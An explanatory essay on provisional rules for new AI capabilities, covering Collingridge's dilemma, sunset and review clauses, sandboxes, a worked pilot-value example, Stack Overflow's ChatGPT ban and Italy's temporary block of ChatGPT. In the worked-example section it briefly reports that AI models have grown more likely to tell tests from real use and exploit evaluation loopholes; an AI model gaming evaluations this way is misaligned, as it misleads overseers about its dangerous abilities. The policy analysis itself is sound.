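# Provisional rules for new AI capabilities

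## What provisional rules are and why they are used

A provisional rule is a rule that its makers say, when they adopt it, they will reconsider once they know more. Examples from ordinary law include emergency orders, trial schemes and statutes with an expiry date. Since late 2022, provisional rules have spread in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems keep gaining abilities, such as writing working software or imitating a particular person's voice, before anyone has seen the effects of their wide use. Websites, data protection authorities, school systems, legislatures and AI companies have all written rules that they described as temporary.

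Promising to reconsider a rule is easy when the rule is adopted, but keeping that promise requires evidence and a person with the authority to act on it. The text of the rule may provide for both or neither.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual case for provisional rules starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that by then "control has become costly and slow".

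Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment, and he thought other obstacles added to it. Competition between firms or countries narrows everyone's attention to one version of the technology. Experts who work for its promoters become dogmatic in defending it. Large installations with long lead times and high capital costs slow any change of course, whatever people have learned by then.

AI use could also become hard to reverse even if nobody defends it. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population whose members do a task either with their own skill or with AI. They tend to copy more successful peers, and their skill grows with practice and fades as they rely on AI. The population can settle into either high or low AI use, and a period of low prices can push it into high use that persists after prices rise again.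 The result comes from equations and simulations, so it does not yet show how strong the effect is among real workers. If the model is roughly right, though, the assurance that AI can always be withdrawn later is weaker than it sounds.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that industrial democracies controlled many technological risks rather well despite this dilemma. Regulators cleaned up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they succeeded partly because even a new engine emits substances whose behaviour scientists already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, with layers of redundant safety equipment. The article finds control most difficult where the mechanism of harm is new, where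 the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is diffuse and loosely defined. General-purpose AI fits all three descriptions well.

Rules can become entrenched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective measures, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Kevin Frazier's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* gives an example of lock-in from American road safety law. A regulation requires truck drivers to set out warning triangles around a parked truck, which a driverless truck cannot do. Markers built into the vehicle would serve the same purpose, but the old rule persists.

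A provisional rule is an attempt to act early without that lock-in, which is close to what Collingridge himself recommended. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He put little faith in better forecasting and wanted decisions whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct easily. He called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost" and advised keeping it low, for instance by preferring options with small fixed costs and by keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against more powerful interests.

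### The instruments

Most provisional rules take one of six forms. The examples below all concern the same hypothetical product, an AI phone assistant that makes calls in its owner's voice.

| Instrument | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measure | A rule or order meant to hold until an investigation ends or a fuller rule replaces it | A regulator orders the maker to stop signing up new users while it investigates a fraud complaint. |
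| Sunset clause | A provision under which a rule expires on a set date unless someone acts to renew it | A law makes the assistant announce that it is a machine, and lapses on 31 December 2028 unless parliament renews it. |
| Review clause | A duty to re-examine a rule by a set date, while the rule stays in force whatever the review finds | The same law has no expiry date, but the minister must report on it by the end of 2028. |
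| Pilot | Permission to use a technology on a limited scale, for a limited time, under observation | Five hundred households may use the assistant for six months while researchers log complaints. |
| Regulatory sandbox | A program in which a regulator supervises pilots and may relax particular rules for participants | The telephone regulator admits four companies and suspends one caller-identification rule for them. |
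| Moratorium | A temporary halt to an activity, or to making rules about it | A city bars its offices from using the assistant for a year; or a state forbids its cities to regulate it for three. |

Sunset and review clauses look similar but work very differently. The British government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) define a sunset provision as one under which legislation ceases to have effect at a particular time, and a review provision as one that requires someone to review the legislation's effectiveness. If nobody acts, a law with a sunset clause expires, while a law with only a review clause stays in force. The 2013 Act added *Interpretation Act 1978, Section 14A* (2013), which lets ministers include either kind of clause in the detailed rules they make under an Act of Parliament. A review clause may require the minister to consider whether the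 rule's objectives remain appropriate and whether there is another way to achieve them, but the section doesn't specify what must happen as a result of the minister's conclusions.

Automatic expiry can also be postponed. Under Australian law, most rules made by ministers and agencies lapse on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after their tenth anniversary. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025) explains the exceptions. The Attorney-General can defer the date by up to two years, or move it by up to five so that an agency can review several related rules together. Either house of parliament can vote to keep a rule in force for another ten years, and the rule then doesn't have to be redrafted. The note also warns that agencies frequently underestimate the work of reviewing and rewriting an expiring rule, which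 gives overworked officials good reason to seek a deferral.

A regulatory sandbox lets real effects occur so that the regulator can observe them, as Ruschemeier notes in *Thinking Outside the Box?*. This is nearly the opposite of a sandbox's purpose in computing, where the term originated and means a sealed-off area in which a program can do no damage elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act defines its version as a controlled framework, run by a public authority, in which companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time under a written plan. Sandboxes often rest on a legal provision that lets authorities apply the law flexibly, case by case, to the testing of something new. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Regulatory Sandboxes and Experimentation Clauses* (2020) call such a provision an experimentation clause. A sandbox does not have to relax any rules. The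 French data protection authority ran one for education technology that offered participants legal and technical help but no exemption from enforcement.

### Five questions about any provisional rule

An instrument's name is a poor guide to how long a rule will last or whether anyone will learn from it, and the answers to five questions are more useful.

1. What ends it? The exit condition is the stated fact, test result or decision that ends or changes the rule. "Until the fraud investigation closes" is an exit condition. "Until the technology matures" is hardly one, since two honest people could disagree for ever about whether the day had come.

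2. What applies if nobody acts? This is the default at expiry, and it decides who has to do the work. When a ban lapses by default, its supporters must assemble a majority to keep it; when it continues by default, its opponents must. An expiry date is therefore not cautious or permissive in itself. A lapsed ban leaves the product legal, and a lapsed pilot permit leaves it illegal.

3. What evidence must someone gather? The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) advises regulators and participants to agree on the time period, the data collection, the performance indicators and an exit plan before a sandbox opens. Companies that apply should state in advance what would count as success. Frazier would go further and write experiments into AI statutes, with some laboratories following one testing procedure and others another, so that legislators could compare the results.

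4. Who decides? The people who hold the evidence often lack the power to use it. Ruschemeier raises this about sandboxes: the supervising authority learns how the technology behaves, but only the legislature can change the law. Somebody has to carry the findings from one to the other, at a moment when the legislature has time for them.

5. Who can make others comply? A regulator may be able to fine a company and a website can suspend an account, whereas the signatories of an open letter can do neither. Formal models of regulation tend to take enforcement for granted. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, derive the best form for a cap on the growth of a risky technology and then leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would monitor it.

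### Four outcomes

Suppose the law requiring the phone assistant to say it is a machine has been in force for three years. Parliament might then review the fraud figures and how call recipients reacted, and amend the law, repeal it or keep it. This is revision on evidence, and a rule handled this way is a revisable rule. Keeping the law unchanged also counts, provided that someone decided to keep it based on what was learned in those three years.

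The law may instead stay in force because nobody decides whether it should, which makes it a sticky rule. It may be an ignored rule, with assistants making unannounced calls and no one stopping them. Or parliament may change the law for reasons unrelated to what anyone learned, such as a new government wanting fewer regulations, a trading partner objecting, or the sponsor losing her seat.

These outcomes can overlap. A rule can remain formally in force but be ignored in practice, and politicians who have already decided will often cite whatever evidence is available. A fair test of whether evidence influenced a decision is whether the decision would have been different if the evidence had pointed the other way. Outsiders can seldom establish this easily, but the timing of a decision and its stated reasons usually give some indication.

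### A worked example

Suppose a regulator believes that the phone assistant is harmful with probability 0.3. Full use is worth +10 a year if the product is benign and −30 a year if it is harmful, in whatever units the regulator uses for benefits and damage. Permanent permission then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 a year, or −10 over five years. A permanent ban is worth 0, so if those are the only two choices, the regulator should ban the product even though it is probably benign.

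A one-year pilot at 10% of full scale is worth −0.2 on average, and we assume it reveals whether the assistant is benign or harmful. If the assistant is benign, the regulator permits full use and society gains 10 in each of the next four years; if it is harmful, the regulator bans it. The five-year value is −0.2 + 0.7 × 40 = 27.8. If the regulator makes no decision and the pilot continues at 10%, the five-year value is −1.0, so all of the gain comes from the decision after the pilot.

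Let r be the probability that someone takes that decision and follows the evidence. The pilot is then worth −1.0 + 28.8r, which beats a ban once r exceeds about 0.03, so a small pilot is worth running even if the regulator follows through on only one in twenty. A one-year trial at full scale provides the same information, but it is worth 26 if the decision follows and −10 if the trial continues without one. Its value is therefore −10 + 36r, which beats a ban only if r exceeds about 0.28. How high r is in practice is a question for research on whether temporary laws end or improve.

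Changing the assumptions changes the verdict, sometimes completely.

| One-year trial | Value if the decision follows the evidence | Value if nobody decides | r needed to beat a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% scale, reveals the truth | 27.8 | −1.0 | 0.03 |
| Full scale, reveals the truth | 26.0 | −10.0 | 0.28 |
| 10% scale, harm continues after withdrawal | 24.2 | −1.0 | 0.04 |
| Full scale, harm continues after withdrawal | −10.0 | −10.0 | No value is enough |
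| 10% scale, teaches nothing | −0.2 | −1.0 | No value is enough |
| 10% scale, always looks benign | −8.2 | −1.0 | No value is enough |

The third and fourth rows assume that harm is irreversible, so any damage the trial starts continues at the same rate through the fifth year, even if the regulator bans the capability. A full-scale trial is then worth exactly as much as permanent permission, because the regulator learns whether the capability is harmful too late to act on it. The small pilot keeps its advantage because it makes only a tenth of the damage irreversible. It would lose that advantage if the capability could spread beyond the pilot, for instance because one participant copied the software and gave it to everybody.

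The example generously assumes that a small trial produces as much information as a large one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead models the chance of learning as growing with the number of users. A trial with μ users produces information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain and α is less than 1. If κ is the whole population and α is one half, a 10% pilot produces information with probability of about 0.32. If it produces none, a regulator who decides at all falls back on the ban. The expected value in the invented example then becomes 28r√s − (10 − 8r)s for a trial covering a share s of the population. When r is above roughly 0.45, the best trial covers everyone, because the regulator is likely enough to use the extra information. When r is 0.2, the best trial covers about 11% of the population.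 A regulator with a poor record of revisiting its own rules should therefore run smaller pilots. Irreversible harm is also a reason for smaller pilots, even when revision is certain, because the value of the full-scale trial again falls to −10 while the 10% pilot remains better than a ban.

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a policy much like the pilot in the example. They assume that developers expect less harm than the rest of society does and that the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs, which rules out a simple tax on expected damage. The best policy in their model has two stages. The regulator first either allows release or requires a limited test. After the test, it either permits wide release or withdraws the product. They also assume that the regulator always carries out the second stage, which is equivalent to setting r at 1.

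Koh and Sanguanmoo partly explain when that assumption is safe. They distinguish learning by doing, which requires more use, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, so caution now preserves the option of stopping later. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which is adjusted as information comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the developer learns or what the developer wants. They also prove that it is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never later have reason to abandon for a better one. These results address a regulator's incentives, but not a shortage of staff or a legislature that has moved on to other business.

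The last two rows of the table concern pilots that fail to inform. A pilot that teaches nothing is a small waste, but one that makes a harmful product look safe is far worse. A regulator who follows the evidence will then permit the product fully, and the result is worse than if everyone had forgotten the pilot. There are reasons to expect this with AI. Some side effects take time to appear, and a one-year trial of any size cannot show a harm that takes three years to develop. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Even the risk of a false all-clear reduces the value of following the evidence. If a harmful assistant passes the pilot with probability m, that value is 27.8 − 36m, so it falls by 3.6 for each ten-percentage-point increase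 in m.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that uncertainty about a complex system is permanent and no study can remove it. On this view, no pilot can reveal "the truth", because the truth changes as more people use the system and adapt to it. The paper still recommends treating regulation as provisional and giving institutions the authority to adapt rules to what they observe. If so, a single review at the end of the first year would not be enough. The regulator would have to review the rules repeatedly, and a low r would cause harm each time.

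## Stack Overflow's temporary ban on ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow's moderators wrote one of the first provisional rules of the chatbot era and set no date for reviewing it. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Readers vote answers up or down, and volunteer moderators remove posts that break the rules. The company behind it also runs the other Stack Exchange sites, which work similarly and cover subjects from mathematics to role-playing games. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days later, as Liu recounts in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), Stack Overflow banned answers generated with it.

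### The announcement and its later wording

The moderators' main complaint was that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked right. Their announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, added that many posters had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check what they posted. Users had already posted thousands of these answers, and the volunteers could not keep up because spotting a bad one often took a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject. To illustrate with invented figures, if producing an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten, one poster can occupy ten volunteers.

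VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators as calling ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers "too low". They did not name a rate that would be high enough. The ban's immediate aim, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, was to slow the flow of ChatGPT answers. Candid.Technology's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT* reported that the moderators would then discuss a final policy with company staff and, most likely, on the site's "meta" forum, where users debate its rules. The ban would stay in force until that discussion, which had no deadline and did not require any particular evidence.

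The announcement's original title was "Temporary policy: ChatGPT is banned". The title later became "Policy", and the ban grew to cover all generative AI. By May 2024 it also covered rewording. A news report quoted in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* described a standing policy against using AI for "writing or rewording" any question or answer. A copy of the policy dated July 2026 still shows the ban.

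The original reasons for the ban don't cover its extension to rewording. A programmer who knows the answer and asks a chatbot to tidy her English can still verify what she posts. But the extension makes the ban easier to enforce, because otherwise anyone accused of posting a chatbot's answer could reply that the chatbot had only corrected the grammar.

### The dispute over detection

The ban depended on moderators recognising AI text. They looked for telltale signs in posts, and some used detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. In late May 2023 the company told moderators across the network to stop relying on detectors because it was worried about false positives, in which people lose posts or accounts over text they wrote themselves.

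A hypothetical example shows why that worry is reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are AI-written, and a detector flags 80% of the AI answers and only 5% of the human ones. It would flag 80 AI answers and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged answers would be by people wrongly accused of using AI.

The new instruction restricted much more than the use of detectors. A moderator of Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, explained in the discussion *Timeline for Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* (2023) that moderators now had to judge AI posts exactly as they judged human ones, except in extremely rare cases. Each site could still have a ban, and a company employee changed the discussion's title because he thought it deceptively suggested that they could not. The moderator replied that a policy against AI posts means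 little "when there is no allowable way to identify them".

Cody Gray, a Stack Overflow moderator, described another problem in the same discussion. Posting ChatGPT's text without credit was plagiarism under long-standing rules. But moderators could accuse someone of using ChatGPT only if the person had admitted it, and a person who had admitted it was no longer plagiarising. For a while, this meant moderators could hardly enforce the ban. They considered removing AI answers for low quality instead, but then they would have had to judge the technical merits of each answer, the work that had overwhelmed the site in December, and could no longer have told suspended users the real reason for their suspension.

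On 5 June 2023 moderators and users began a strike. One signatory wrote in the blog post *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023) that the dispute looked like the work of an overconfident chief executive who had not tried to understand the policy's consequences. Volunteers also shut down the system they had built to catch spam, and spam often stayed up for half an hour or more, according to one participant cited in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The strikers had considerable bargaining power because the company employed far too few people to replace them.

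Stack Exchange and the moderators settled in early August. Moderators could again remove a post as AI-written if it showed one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones, DevClass reported. The company also promised to keep publishing copies of the sites' content and to change how it communicated with moderators. It replaced its earlier detector policy, which a staff member called "obviously flawed", with an interim policy. Staff could now ask a moderator which signs had justified a removal. The interim policy was to last until a working group of moderators, staff and others recommended a permanent one, again with no deadline.

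Requiring several signs protects innocent authors but lets more AI text through. In the invented example, suppose each of three weak signs appears in 70% of AI answers and 20% of human ones, and a moderator acts only when all three appear. If the signs are independent, the moderator removes about 34 of the 100 AI answers and 7 of the 900 human ones. That is far fewer false accusations than the detector made, but about two thirds of the AI answers stay up. Real signs are rarely independent, because a person who writes long, formal paragraphs may trigger several at once.

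The moderators asked the company to keep the list of signs secret, because anyone who knew the signs could evade detection. Their request was sensible, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often moderators accuse the wrong person. One user who supported secrecy suggested removing the list from the policy. The policy was part of an agreement that every moderator signs, so changing it was slow, whereas the signs would change with each new model. Keeping the list separate would have let moderators update it easily, in line with Collingridge's recommendation to keep the "control cost" low.

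The new rules restored enforcement, at least at first. A moderator of another site in the network wrote that, apart from the size of suspensions, his work was more or less back to what it was before. Another user warned that flagged posts would wait a long time because of the backlog.

To look for AI text that got past moderators elsewhere in the network, Liu counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites other than Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend, while the largest rise among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words was about 7%. On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, the AI-typical words rose about 29% relative to comparison words, and on the most heavily edited third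 they did not change. AI text therefore probably reached many sites while rules like Stack Overflow's were spreading through the network. But Liu had no record of which sites had a rule or when they adopted it, so his figures don't show whether the bans reduced AI use.

### Measuring what the ban did

Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, in *Unraveling the Impact*, a study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, tried to isolate the ban's effect. They compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit, using a method called difference-in-differences:

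effect of the ban = (change on Stack Overflow) − (change on AskProgramming)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both forums equally, such as a holiday. It gives the right answer only if the two forums would have changed by the same amount without the ban. The researchers measured the posts' length, positivity of tone and complexity of language, and used votes as a sign of quality.

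After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more positive and more complex relative to those on AskProgramming, and they received more upvotes. The content of questions did not noticeably change. Users posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis in *Unraveling the Impact* found fewer first-time contributors. The paper's online appendix gives these estimates from robustness checks, which repeat the analysis in a different way to see whether the results hold.

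| Outcome | Estimated effect of the ban | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per answer | +0.81 | 0.23 |
| Words per answer | +0.37 | 0.12 |
| Positivity of answers | +0.027 | 0.007 |
| Complexity of answers | +0.24 | 0.11 |
| Answers per user per week | −1.20 | 0.18 |
| Questions per user per week | −0.11 | 0.11 |

The result for votes is the most relevant to the ban's purpose. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.26 extra votes per answer, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The increase in length is statistically significant but trivial if the unit is a single word, as it appears to be. The estimated fall in questions in this check is consistent with no change.

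The estimated fall in answers depends heavily on which users the analysis includes. The figure of −1.20 comes from about 143,000 observations, each covering one user in one week. Another analysis in the appendix, with about 12 million observations, lets the effect vary with users' reputation, the score they earn from other people's votes. Its baseline estimate is only −0.08 answers a week, with larger falls among users with higher reputations. If that pattern is real, the ban coincided with fewer answers from some of the people best able to check other users' answers.

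To find out why human answers might improve, the researchers also ran an experiment with 440 people recruited online. Participants imagined answering a question on a forum that had banned AI and rated how their behaviour would change, from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase). The average was +0.62 for effort, +0.38 for friendliness and +0.11 for depth of knowledge. Borwankar and colleagues take this as evidence that contributors respond to a ban by displaying their expertise. It is weak evidence about Stack Overflow, since participants were predicting their behaviour on an imaginary forum and most people like to think they would make an effort. The predicted increase in depth of knowledge, which matters most to a programmer seeking help, was also tiny.

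The study's main difficulty is that only five days separate ChatGPT's release from the ban, so there is almost no period in which ChatGPT was available and Stack Overflow had not banned its answers. If ChatGPT itself affected the two forums differently, the estimated effect of the ban includes that difference. The researchers repeated the comparison using Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, which began months after the release, and found a similar pattern. This gives the result some support, but blocking a country's access to ChatGPT is different from banning its answers on one website.

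ChatGPT probably affected the forums differently. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied Stack Overflow and developer communities on Reddit and attributed a decline in activity on Stack Overflow to ChatGPT. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with four other question-and-answer sites and estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting by 15.6%, with the effect reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Neither study separates the effect of ChatGPT from that of the ban any better than the study of the ban does. Still, a programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot in seconds has an obvious reason to stop posting, whatever the forum's rules, so I think ChatGPT caused most of the decline in posting.

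The apparent gain in quality has other possible explanations. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found that voting on Stack Overflow stayed fairly stable after ChatGPT's release and concluded that quality had not meaningfully changed. This is consistent with the apparent gain if answers on AskProgramming got worse as AI text arrived there, because Stack Overflow would then have improved only by comparison. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) found that questions became harder and answers longer after ChatGPT, which could happen if people took their easy questions to the chatbot. Moderators may also raise the average quality by deleting bad answers, which helps readers even if contributors write no better than before.

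### Why the ban lasted

The best argument that the ban lasted because it worked starts with the strike. Volunteers stopped work for about two months to regain the power to enforce the ban, and they probably wouldn't have done that for a rule they thought useless. The company gave way, so in August 2023 people with authority did effectively decide to keep the ban. Evidence from that year supported them. Liu describes a study in which users compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, yet users preferred them about a third of the time, usually for their style. When CIO Dive asked the company about Purdue University research on ChatGPT's errors, a Stack Overflow director said the findings were not surprising.

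The ban also took little away from readers, since anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could get one directly. A site that people visit for a second opinion from a human loses its purpose if it gives them the chatbot's answer again.

The opposing argument is that these were judgements about the models of 2022 and 2023, and that the rule did not require anyone to repeat them. The settlement covered how to identify AI posts, but not whether their accuracy still justified a ban. It is unclear whether the moderators ever tested later models against the original complaint. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reports that AI came to handle routine questions, such as those about syntax, better than before. AI use also became normal among the people the ban addresses. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using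 AI tools in the company's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In a 2023 video reported by Slashdot, the company's own chief executive said AI could help users draft questions for the community, which is difficult to reconcile with a ban on AI-written questions.

The flood of posts has ended as well. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that new questions fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 969 in September 2026, about 32 a day. Expert contributors have left too, so checking answers may still be hard. But an emergency measure against thousands of unchecked answers needs a new justification when so few questions arrive.

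The ban may now have a justification other than inaccurate answers. By the summer of 2023 the moderators were objecting to plagiarism as well as errors, and greater accuracy would not prevent plagiarism. The company also sells access to its archive for AI development, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the archive human-written. If these are now the real grounds for the ban, evidence that models had become accurate would not end it.

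The strike makes the ban look like a deliberate choice in 2023. Since then, the case for calling it a sticky rule is stronger, because its main factual premises have changed and its text never required anyone to recheck them. A review would take fairly little work. Moderators could collect answers to 200 recent questions from current models and from people, then ask experts to grade them without knowing which were which and to record how long each answer took to check. Moderators might still prefer a site written by people, but they would then be adopting a permanent rule for a different reason from the one they gave in December 2022.

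## Temporary blocks on chatbots in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia

Four months after Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers without setting a review date, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. The Garante then gave OpenAI a list of requirements, and ChatGPT returned after OpenAI met most of them. The legal case that began with the block has lasted far longer, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

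### The order of 30 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Press reports of the bug led the Garante to investigate, but its order of 30 March does not mention the bug (Garante, 2023). The order makes the broader complaints that OpenAI had not told people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, what it did with their data, and that it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over. It alleged breaches of five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's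 main privacy law.

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante used this power as an interim measure, to stop OpenAI processing the data of people in Italy until the investigation ended. The order did not require internet providers to block the website, but a chatbot has to process a question to answer it, so OpenAI cut off Italian users. Liguori and Foco (2023) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that OpenAI also told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. Defying the order could have led to a fine or a prison sentence of up to two years.

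The Garante's president signed the order alone, using a power for urgent cases. Such an order is void unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days. The board ratified this one on 8 April, which removed the automatic expiry. The only stated condition for ending the block was then the outcome of the investigation. The investigation took until November 2024, so the block could have lasted nineteen months if the Garante had not added other conditions for lifting it.

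### Nine conditions

OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April and asked in writing for an end to the block. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The block was to be suspended once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined the company, records OpenAI's response to each condition.

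| Condition | Due in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and a help page |
| 2. Let non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added a form for objections and deletion requests |
| 3. Let people correct false data about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Said it was still researching correction; took requests by email or form |
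| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training; choose consent or "legitimate interest" | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users opt out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' ages and exclude minors | 30 April | Excluded under-13s; let people aged 13 to 17 in if they said a parent had agreed |
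| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Listed options in May; chose a contractor on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in all the main media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a small campaign without agreeing it first |

OpenAI did not meet all seven of the urgent conditions as written. It had no reliable way to correct what ChatGPT said about a person. Its age question was also looser than the one described in the Garante's press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), under which new users would have to declare that they were over 18. The Garante did not insist on either point. Its statement on the day ChatGPT returned, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, mostly describes what OpenAI had told it by letter. The Garante is unlikely to have tested much of this, because the letter was dated the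 same day.

Most of the urgent conditions were easy to meet and check. OpenAI could add a privacy notice or an opt-out form within weeks without learning anything new about its models, and checking for them only required looking at the website. Correction was harder because it depended on how language models store facts, and it was the one condition OpenAI described as unfinished. The Garante asked OpenAI only to choose between two options for the legal basis, and kept the right to examine the choice later.

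Still, the changes were real, and OpenAI offered several of them beyond Italy. The new objection form was for users across the European Union, according to *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023). Even a critic of Europe's record on fining AI companies credits the block with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age check, and thinks OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily (*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026).

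OpenAI had more trouble with the two conditions that had later deadlines. In May it listed five ways to verify ages and complained that European authorities had no shared position. The Garante replied that choosing was OpenAI's job. OpenAI hired Yoti, a company that could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. That error makes a selfie nearly useless for telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. The Garante never assessed whether the system was good enough, according to Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*.

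OpenAI reported that its campaign consisted of an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper, paid notices in the print editions of two newspapers on a single day, a web page, and a video it hoped to make with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly because it had agreed to none of this. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, which the Garante also judged inadequate. The Garante had reserved the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI did not meet the conditions, but it did not restore the block. OpenAI called the dispute a misunderstanding, but the campaign was more likely thin because the company had less to gain from pleasing the Garante once ChatGPT was back online.

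### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after the block ended. The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, heard its defence that spring, and fined it €15 million in a decision dated 2 November and published on 20 December. The fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign, its first use of that power.

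The decision covers OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, apart from the failed campaign. It found, for instance, that the privacy policy was available only in English and told non-users nothing about training. OpenAI also could not prove that it had settled on a legal basis before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Its first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023, and a second document was undated. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, had not expected a mass consumer service, and had no GDPR duties until people in Europe took it up.

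These findings concern missing notices and paperwork. The Garante did not decide the harder questions of whether "legitimate interest" can justify training on data about millions of people who never agreed to it, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about individuals violate the GDPR's accuracy rule. It considered both matters ongoing and, as Chiara explains, sent them to Ireland's data protection authority. It counted OpenAI's corrective measures in the company's favour when setting the fine, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT now complied with the law.

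The file went to Ireland under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule. When a company processes data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment leads the case. A company without an EU establishment can face a separate case in each country. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, but the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. That was three weeks after the Garante sent its charges and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

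OpenAI sued, and the court in Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held a hearing and annulled the whole decision, including the campaign. OpenAI had raised ten grounds, and the court decided the case on the first, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the full reasons became available on 28 May.

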